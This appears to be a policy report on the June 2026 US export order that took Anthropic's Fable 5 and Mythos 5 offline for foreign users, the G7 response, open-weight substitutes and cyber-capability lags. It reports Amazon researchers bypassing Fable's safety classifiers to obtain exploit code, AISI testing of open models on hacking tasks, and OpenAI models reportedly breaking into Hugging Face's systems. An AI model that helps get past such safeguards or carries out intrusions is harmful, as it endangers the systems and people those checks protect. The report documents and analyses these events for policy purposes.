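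Hosting data centres did not protect users in June 2026, when the US order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off foreigners. Chatham House had warned earlier that month that aligning with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. It also noted that Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU were among the few outside the US to receive or be offered Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. Neither Britain nor the EU hosts much frontier capacity, so hosting probably does not explain why they were included.

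An American company can promise a host country the same models as its American customers, but it cannot guarantee access if the US government forbids it. The host could ask for something the company is better able to deliver, such as control of a share of the chips whenever the company withdraws its models. Local users could then run open-weight models on those chips. G42's share of the UAE's chips comes closest to this arrangement, although G42 still needs American licences to buy more.

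## The US order that cut off foreign users, April to July 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Allied governments had no warning. Their leaders raised the matter with American officials at the G7 summit in Evian, which began three days later. On 1 July one of the models went back on sale worldwide. Most of the evidence about why the US government relented concerns Anthropic, and the allies got no written guarantee, although the sequence looks like a success for allied bargaining.

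### From a restricted release to a shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and agencies, which it called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, and Anthropic wanted the group's members to use it to repair their own systems. By June it had given access to health, power, water and communications organisations, among others, in "more than 15 countries", according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The EU also wanted access, to study the model's implications, and Anthropic offered it in early June after weeks of talks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU had dealt directly with the company, as Leicht advises allies to do, and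 this seemed to be working.

On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and block those that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Before the June launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get around the new safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

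Amazon researchers nevertheless found a way around them, using prompts that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took these concerns to the White House. Officials had reason to take Jassy seriously, since Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

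Accounts of the next few hours conflict. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the government turned to export controls as a last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also gives Anthropic's account, that a tester had found a narrow technique that exposed a few minor flaws. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company reportedly had ninety minutes to respond (Christakis, *The Anthropic episode*). The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and within hours both models were offline.

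Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But according to Christakis, the New York Times also reported that some of the officials involved came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. If they were right, hackers could still get the same capabilities elsewhere, and the order took a useful defensive tool away from banks and hospitals in allied countries.

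### How export law reached a model on an American server

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, in which its export bureau, BIS, tells a particular company that certain exports now require a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish a proposal or invite comments first. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

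The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in America as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents but applies to, for example, a French engineer working at Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa. The letter explicitly included the company's own foreign employees.

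Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and the order left no time to build one, so it could not block only foreign users. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a Canadian employee might be using an American company's account. The only safe way to comply was to disable both models for all customers. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

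Lawyers were struck by how far the letter stretched existing law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The Diffusion Framework had covered only model weights.
- In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS had advised that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. Companies had relied on this advice ever since. A bill to extend export law to remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked the power.
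- One of the letter's two legal grounds concerns items that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The department used it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

The other ground was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Rozenshtein still found the legal basis plausible. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself count as technology. That would justify blocking such answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop dangerous answers, which was the point the two sides disputed. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada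 sued to overturn the order, but the department lifted the controls after 18 days, which gave the courts little time to rule.

The new legal theory matters a good deal to allies because it covers remote use, which the Diffusion Framework did not restrict. Under the June letter, even a hospital in London could not use the models over the internet.

### What allies asked for at Evian

French politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left treated the shutdown as proof that France depended too much on American technology. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu argued that France could not rely on the "goodwill of certain partners", as ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus* reported. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government said it was astonished on the night of the shutdown and warned that losing access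 to such a model would harm the country's development and prosperity.

The G7 leaders met from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, several delegations discussed wider access to the models with American representatives, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter three days earlier. They considered a scheme in which "trusted partners" could use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences. Diplomats told Reuters that these partners might be countries or companies. The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with allies and remained committed to addressing its security concerns about the model.

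President Macron pressed the United States hardest. He welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction and urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself (Newsday, 2026). His main argument was that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He also promised more funding for French AI as insurance, and discussed the options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Bloomberg, 2026, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*).

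Macron's warning about customers was meant to persuade Washington that it would lose more without a deal than it thought. The funding was meant to give France a better alternative to a deal, but French developers would need years to produce a substitute for Mythos, and Macron wanted access within weeks.

Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, was much gentler, even though the EU had just lost the access Anthropic had offered it. She praised American efforts to make AI companies behave responsibly and said it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models. She also described the two economies as complementary, with the United States providing frontier models and Europe a leading market for industrial AI, according to The National (2026). She asked for governments to exchange information and for independent bodies to evaluate models before release.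 Reuters reported that she told the leaders, "We test planes before flying them." Neither she nor Macron is publicly known to have threatened to withhold anything from the United States.

The leaders put little of this in writing. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, they ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks, ask an existing group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate", and encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. They do not promise anyone access to a model. Their call for all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions" appears in a passage about energy.

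The summit produced nine agreed statements, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, but none was devoted to AI. At the closing press conference, Macron announced that several democracies would build a platform for common standards and for sharing information on security, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise it (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) also quotes an agreement among the leaders on impartial evaluations and common methods for assessing models. The agreement could help governments judge a model's risks, but it gives them no right to use the model.

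The follow-up was slow. In late September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still talking to other governments about an AI safety organisation (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October and produced a chair's statement on AI security that included a high-level group of specialists only as an option (春夏冬, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, 2026). No G7 government has published a written guarantee of access to American models.

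### The American organisations that went first

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Diplomats at Evian had used "trusted partners" to mean the allies they hoped would be included, but the partners in the letter were all American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

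OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, at about the same time. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected to release them more widely within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. An executive order of 2 June had already asked developers to submit new models for voluntary testing 30 days before release.

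No export letter to OpenAI is publicly known, so the company seems to have limited GPT-5.6 in response to a request alone. Those limits were milder than the order to Anthropic, but they are harder for an ally to contest, because a company's voluntary choice of customers gives no one an order to challenge in court. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have also let the government approve who may use their most advanced systems.

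The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on the evening of 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), but the models did not return on the same terms.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
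| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations |

A German software company therefore got its best coding tool back in less than three weeks, while a German power company that wanted to use Mythos 5 to look for security vulnerabilities in its network was still waiting. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, so it was still consulting the government about which allies could have the model after the controls ended. The Commerce Department had also kept the power to withdraw access again.

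### A kill switch, or a clumsy safety measure?

Woodward and Rogoyski treat the episode as proof that the US government can withdraw a frontier model from the whole world within days and without notice, even from allies. Until then, the danger had been theoretical. Customers usually have no claim against the developer, because it is obeying the law. Ordinary plans for supplier failure don't help much either, since the supplier is still operating but is forbidden to serve these customers. The government published no criteria for its decision, so allies can't tell what would trigger another one.

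On 5 June, the Trump administration issued a national security memorandum instructing agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces depend. A week later, as Just Security observes, the government made Anthropic cut off a model that allied governments considered important to their own security.

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, rejects the idea that Washington had aimed a "kill switch" at Europe. The government's first request was reportedly that Anthropic withdraw the model from all users, Americans included. When Anthropic refused, officials needed a law that would work immediately, and export control was the strongest one available. Christakis goes through the alternatives:

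- The main emergency-powers law requires the President to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and it has an exemption for informational materials.
- The Defense Production Act is designed to direct production, and fits a product recall badly.
- The United States has no equivalent for AI of the power to recall a dangerous medicine.

Export law can restrict foreigners but offers no obvious way to stop Americans from using an American product at home. On this view, the order singled out foreigners because export law does, and it achieved what officials had wanted from the beginning, which was to make the models unavailable in the United States as well as abroad. Christakis still criticises the secrecy, the short deadline and the failure to consult or even notify allies.

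This account of 12 June is convincing, but it explains why the order did not apply to Americans better than why it applied to allies. Export rules can treat friendly countries differently, as the Diffusion Framework did. An exemption for allies would probably have made no difference that weekend, because Anthropic could not tell a Canadian user from a Chinese one. But by 26 June the department was choosing individual organisations to receive Mythos 5, and it could have chosen a British hospital trust or a French grid operator. It chose only American organisations, though the law did not require it to. Officials may have found them easier to vet, or thought their own country's infrastructure came first.

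The order may instead have been aimed at Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, Anthropic was fighting the label in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. According to Rozenshtein, the order looked to Anthropic like an overreaction at best and part of a campaign to punish it at worst. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are evidence against this explanation, because OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration and still had to restrict its models.

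Even if the order was not aimed at allies, that does little to help their bargaining position. When Washington suspended its technology agreement with Britain, it wanted concessions that Britain could negotiate about. In June 2026 Washington wanted nothing from its allies. They lost access as a side effect of a dispute between the US government and an American company, and they could make no concession that would end it. Britain received neither an exemption nor a warning, even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards.

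### Why the government relented

The best direct evidence concerns a technical fix. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model. It also interrupts harmless coding work more often. According to GovCon Wire, which cites CNN, Lutnick said on social media that the department had lifted the controls on Fable after two weeks of work with Anthropic and others in the US government.

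The new classifier may have mattered more as a way for officials to withdraw the order without admitting a mistake than as protection. Researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, thought both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, officials probably had doubts about the order before Anthropic changed anything.

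Anthropic also made promises, some of which extended existing work. It would give designated parts of the US government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quickly report serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting around the safeguards), assign staff to joint research, and set aside significant computing power for government testing. Anthropic has not said that these promises were a condition of getting its models back. But it announced them on the day the controls ended, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce. Allied governments have wanted similar early access since the Bletchley summit in 2023. The US government obtained more of it after stopping the sale of a product for 18 days, which no ally could have done.

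The effect of company lobbying is harder to separate from that of the fix. Anthropic spent the two weeks arguing its case to officials and reviewed the evidence with Amazon, whose report had started the dispute. Its persistence helped, because someone had to convince the government that the problem was small or solved. But there is no public evidence that lobbying would have succeeded without the new classifier and the promises.

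The lifting of the controls is weak evidence that allies had leverage. The case that they did rests mostly on timing. Lutnick heard the allies' complaints on 15 June and lifted the controls two weeks later, about when Macron had predicted progress. But if officials had been trying to satisfy the allies, they would probably have included some allied organisations in the first exemption, nine days after the summit. They included none, and foreign users of Mythos 5 were still waiting for access after the controls ended. There is also no public record of an American official giving allied complaints as a reason for lifting the controls. Allies may still have added to a general sense that the order was doing too much harm.

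Of the explanations for lifting the controls that lack direct evidence, the most plausible is fear of losing customers, above all to Chinese developers. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. CEPA, a Washington think tank, later argued that European and Asian customers had begun looking for less erratic suppliers, and that Chinese open-weight models were attractive because no government could suddenly ban their use. No official has said on record that this was why the government lifted the controls.

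The pattern of releases is consistent with a concern for sales. Fable, which had paying customers all over the world, returned everywhere at once, while Mythos 5, which had only a few users, remained limited to Americans. Safety would explain the same pattern, because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. If fear of losing sales did play a part, allies benefited because they were customers who might leave, much as they had when the administration dropped the Diffusion Framework. The quality of the models their companies could switch to would then have done more to restore their access than anything Macron said at Evian.

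## Open-weight models as a substitute, January 2025 to late 2026

If Washington lifted the June controls partly for fear of losing customers, allies owed some of their restored access to Chinese developers of open-weight models. These models are a good reason to doubt that allied leverage is running out, because as they improve, an American refusal harms allies less. In the bargaining example, they raised the ally's payoff from 27.5 to 37.5 without anyone making a concession.

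The Austrian research institute oiip applies this argument to every country except the US and China. It argues that these countries can get good enough AI without building frontier models. It compares the relationship between open and closed models to a rubber band, and calls this relationship the great equaliser, at least for now. By late 2026, oiip's view was mostly right for ordinary commercial work but much less convincing for cyber-defence, and it depended on Chinese companies continuing to publish open models.

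### From R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming and which anyone could download and use commercially. Alarmed investors wiped almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in a day. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but an ally cut off from American models that spring would have found R1 a poor replacement.

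American companies also published open models, but weaker ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5. On Epoch AI's general index, which combines many benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b scored 141, against 150 for GPT-5 and 146 for an open model that Alibaba had released in July. Chinese developers also used far less computing power. Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scored 148. Epoch AI estimates that training it took less than a tenth of the computation used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative.

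Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 came back on sale. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to work out its answers. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot acknowledged K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to do well on benchmarks and that this had somewhat weakened its performance elsewhere.

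Moonshot then released the weights under a custom licence that lets other organisations run the model on their own machines, TechInformed reported. By August, Cloutier and colleagues thought that K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could do many of the programming and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. A German software company that lost access to Fable 5 in August instead of June would have had a worse but usable alternative.

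In early December the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December.

### How many months behind?

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time since a closed model first scored as well as the open model on a benchmark. On the index that Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a level that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Nobody had published a better open model by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days by then.

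The lag is longer in cybersecurity. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran open and closed models on 70 hacking tasks and several simulated networks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a similar comparison using Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

| Estimate | Open models | Ability tested | Lag |
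|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, spring 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, R1 was 130 and K3 was 95. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the average lag on its general index was three months, slightly less than its 2026 figure. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models from the first nine months of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. But AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models could match the large jump in hacking ability that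 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

By October, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had nearly matched GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on the cybersecurity index, scoring 160 against their 162 and 165, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best closed models had reached 171, and some of these scores rest on only a few tests. A lag that stays at a few months through two years of fast progress is still good news for allies, because their substitute is improving about as quickly as the models it would replace.

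The published lags probably understate how far open models trail, though. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own office, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis.

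The comparisons also tend to leave out models the public can't use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An ally that wants Mythos 5 faces a larger gap than one that wants Fable.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most detailed public evidence on a single open model. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published it on 23 July, before Moonshot had released the weights. They gave K3 two kinds of task.

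ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for milestones that range from crashing the program to running any code, which lets an attacker hijack the target. K3 scored 32 per cent overall. GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking a month earlier, scored 24 per cent.

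The other task, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Full code execution on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
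| Average step reached on the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the simulated network | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

The two institutes called the results preliminary because they had used only a few benchmarks and the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run. They cautioned that their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than their estimates for other models, because it rests on ExploitBench alone. They also noted that the simulated network has no defenders, does not penalise an attacker for setting off alarms, and contains a route that its designers deliberately included. K3's one success therefore shows that it can break into a small, poorly defended network after someone has given it a way in, which is easier than breaking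 into a bank's network.

The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. A French hospital that asked the public version of Fable 5 for help with an exploit would probably trigger the classifiers Anthropic added in June, whereas K3 would try to help. For security work, the practical gap between K3 and the American models the hospital can buy is therefore smaller than the gap in the table.

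The table better shows what an ally loses without access to a model with fewer safeguards, such as Mythos 5, and that loss is large. The gap between one success and six in ten attempts could be partly luck, but the gap between none and 20 in 41 attempts is too large for luck to explain. Defenders as well as attackers need this skill, because a working exploit shows defenders which of their many flaws to fix first.

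### What it takes to run one

Open weights are useful only to someone with the chips to run them. Operators usually compress a model's parameters to save memory. If each of K3's parameters takes up four bits, or half a byte:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

1,400 GB ÷ 144 GB per chip = 9.7

The weights alone therefore fill ten accelerators (specialised AI chips) with 144 gigabytes of memory each. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so an operator would more likely use two servers of eight chips, which have 2,304 gigabytes in total and leave about 900 for users' requests. At eight bits per parameter, which loses less accuracy, the weights would take up 2,800 gigabytes and need 20 chips.

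A ministry, a bank or a large hospital group could afford this. Its data would stay in the building, and no supplier could change or withdraw the model, as AISI points out. Open models are also cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at a simulated network attack cost AISI's testers about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

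Supplying a whole country is much harder. If each pair of servers could serve 1,000 people at once, and 5 million people wanted to use the model at the busiest time of day (both figures are invented), the country would need 5,000 pairs, or 80,000 chips. That is well over the 50,000 that the Diffusion Framework would have allowed Poland over three years.

Nearly all of those chips would be American designs, subject to American export controls. An ally that replaces Fable with K3 therefore still depends on Washington, but a cut-off would hurt it more slowly. The June order took two models offline within hours, whereas a ban on chip exports would leave an ally's existing chips running, and the damage would build up over several years as demand grew and the chips aged. Allies could use that time to negotiate or find another supplier.

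This protection works only for an ally that has the chips at home before a dispute begins. An ally that rents them from an American cloud company could lose them as suddenly as it lost Fable. Clark expects models such as K3 to increase the "sovereign intelligence" of anyone who can run them, but running them is the difficult part for most allies. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states cannot realistically train frontier models but can control the computers on which they run models, and they recommend open-weight models as one hedge among several.

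### Carnegie's four worlds

How much this substitute is worth depends on how AI develops. With two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, sorts the possible futures by two variables: how fast frontier models improve, and how large the frontier premium is. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. The names of the other three suggest where they belong:

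| | Small premium | Large premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

Allied leverage falls fastest in Chokepoint World. Open models drop further behind each month, so the ally's fallback gets worse as American models become more valuable. In this world, Winter-Levy expects the US to have the incentive and the capacity to restrict the best systems. An ally would have more time to negotiate if the premium were large but progress slow. If progress were fast but the premium small, an American refusal would do the ally little harm, and its main worry would be whether its companies and public services could adapt quickly enough.

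Even in Chokepoint World, an ally that makes something the American AI industry cannot replace would keep its leverage, but one whose only strength was its ability to use K3 instead of American models would have little to bargain with. Winter-Levy thinks a position at a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every future and most valuable in the dangerous ones.

Late 2026 has the fast progress of Chokepoint World, but so far only a moderate premium. Raschka's figures suggest how that premium could grow. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 14 points more than Amazon's Ergo, a gap that closed models had taken 84 days to cover. The leading closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap that closed models had covered in 93 days. A lag of about three months therefore meant more than twice as many points in the second case. Points at different places on an index may not be strictly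 comparable, but if the leaders speed up, an ally that stays three months behind has a growing disadvantage.

Winter-Levy's Chokepoint World also requires American developers to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Restricting a model to a few trusted users is one way to do that. So when Anthropic or the US government keeps a model from allies, it may also slow the development of the open models that allies would use instead.

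### Why a few months matter for security

For an accounting firm, using a model that is six months out of date is a nuisance. Leicht thinks it could become a more serious problem, because slightly better AI may let companies outcompete their rivals, much as traders gain enough from a few microseconds' advantage to pay heavily for it. There is little evidence yet that such small differences in AI matter this much in most industries.

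The argument is stronger for cyber-defence. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers get similar abilities from an open model without safeguards. If the lag is six months, an American power company with Mythos 5 has six months to prepare, while a German power company without it can start only when a comparable open model appears, which is also when criminals get it.

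An open model would at least put the German company level with criminals who use the same model, but not with a foreign intelligence service that has a better one. Leicht argues that a country needs AI as good as its adversaries', and no downloadable model meets that standard.

However, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 has been of some use in defending against closed frontier models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used it to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski add that most successful intrusions still result from basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords. A hospital that has not installed last year's updates will gain more from installing them than from using Mythos 5.

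Restrictions also quickly become less effective. Mythos Preview went to a select group in April, and by October anyone could download a model that scored only five points lower on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Allies still need early access for the first few months of a new capability, but after that an American refusal harms them much less.

### Could Beijing stop the releases?

Most of the leading open models come from Chinese companies, so an ally that uses them to reduce its dependence on Washington becomes partly dependent on Beijing. Woodward and Rogoyski find open models both more capable and more politically exposed as a hedge than people usually assume. Washington could press allies not to use Chinese models, and the EU has already said it will adopt security rules in line with American ones. Leicht asks what would stop China from ending its open releases once other countries relied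 on them.

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators might restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, then asked contributors to *China's Mythos Moment* what would happen when a Chinese company built a model as good at hacking as Mythos. Three of them put the chance of an ordinary open release at 20, 35 and 45 per cent. Two of the three thought a staged release, with Chinese ministries and large companies getting access first, was more likely, and the other thought it equally likely. A fourth expected the government to keep the model secret.

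ChinaTalk's contributors gave partly commercial reasons. Chinese developers need revenue to pay for research, and some have already begun keeping models closed. The contributors also saw a political imbalance, because openness brings China diffuse benefits, mostly prestige and trouble for American competitors, while a powerful hacking tool in the hands of foreigners and dissidents would especially alarm the security services.

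On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) gives the main terms:

- The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface.
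- Technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt.
- Open-source exports would qualify for simplified licensing.

The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

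The exemption covers only public models, so it protects those that allies have already downloaded but offers less assurance about models not yet published. Simplified licensing suggests that a developer might need permission to publish a restricted model for the first time. The draft therefore gives Beijing a way to stop future releases but no obvious way to take back past ones. Releases have continued so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the ministry announced the draft.

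If all open releases ended now, allies would still have a model about three months behind the frontier. By December 2027 that model would be at least fifteen months behind. It would do the same work, but the allies' bargaining position would weaken throughout the year.

Beijing could not bring this about alone, because American companies also publish models. Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an ally worried about Chinese software may accept that lag. Leicht notes that the US administration wants American developers to release good open models to take market share from Chinese ones, though companies find it hard to earn money from a model they give away. For now, competition between the two powers keeps good open models available to allies as a fallback, but allies did little to create that competition and could do little to sustain it.

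### Models from Europe, Canada, Japan and South Korea

Allied developers offer some insurance against both governments. In December 2025, Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. The Canadian company Cohere specialises in models that companies and governments can install on their own machines. The Japanese telecoms company NTT sells tsuzumi 2, a much smaller model that can run on a single chip. South Korea's government has organised a competition among domestic companies to build a national model.

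None of these can replace a frontier model. European developers are perhaps 6 to 12 months behind, and Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized economies probably cannot build frontier AI on their own. Some national models also depend on the foreign models they are supposed to replace. In January 2026, South Korea dropped Naver from its competition because Naver's entry reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

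Leicht thinks such companies are worth supporting only within limits. Imitating the leaders may cost more each year as frontier development does, while most of the revenue goes to the leaders. A government that has invested in a national champion may also force hospitals and ministries to use the champion's inferior products, or put off negotiating for American models because it believes its own will soon catch up.

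Allied developers could be more useful as maintainers. If Washington and Beijing both stopped open releases, somebody would have to keep adapting and improving the last models released, as far as their licences allowed. Mistral, Cohere and the Korean companies employ people who know how to do this. They could not keep pace with the frontier, but they could keep an ally's fallback models from going out of date as quickly.

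## Britain loses and regains early access, September and October 2026

Open-weight models can't replace early access, because a government can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. By spring 2026 Britain had more of this access than any other US ally. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before Britain did, and Anthropic kept at least one model from Britain's AI Security Institute. Less than three weeks after the request became public, the White House reportedly dropped it. Britain had lobbied for the reversal and made no known concession, but neither government has published the terms.

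### What the institute does with an unreleased model

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), says in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute has more than a hundred technical experts. Some of them test what models can do in dangerous fields. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes two years of these tests in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology.

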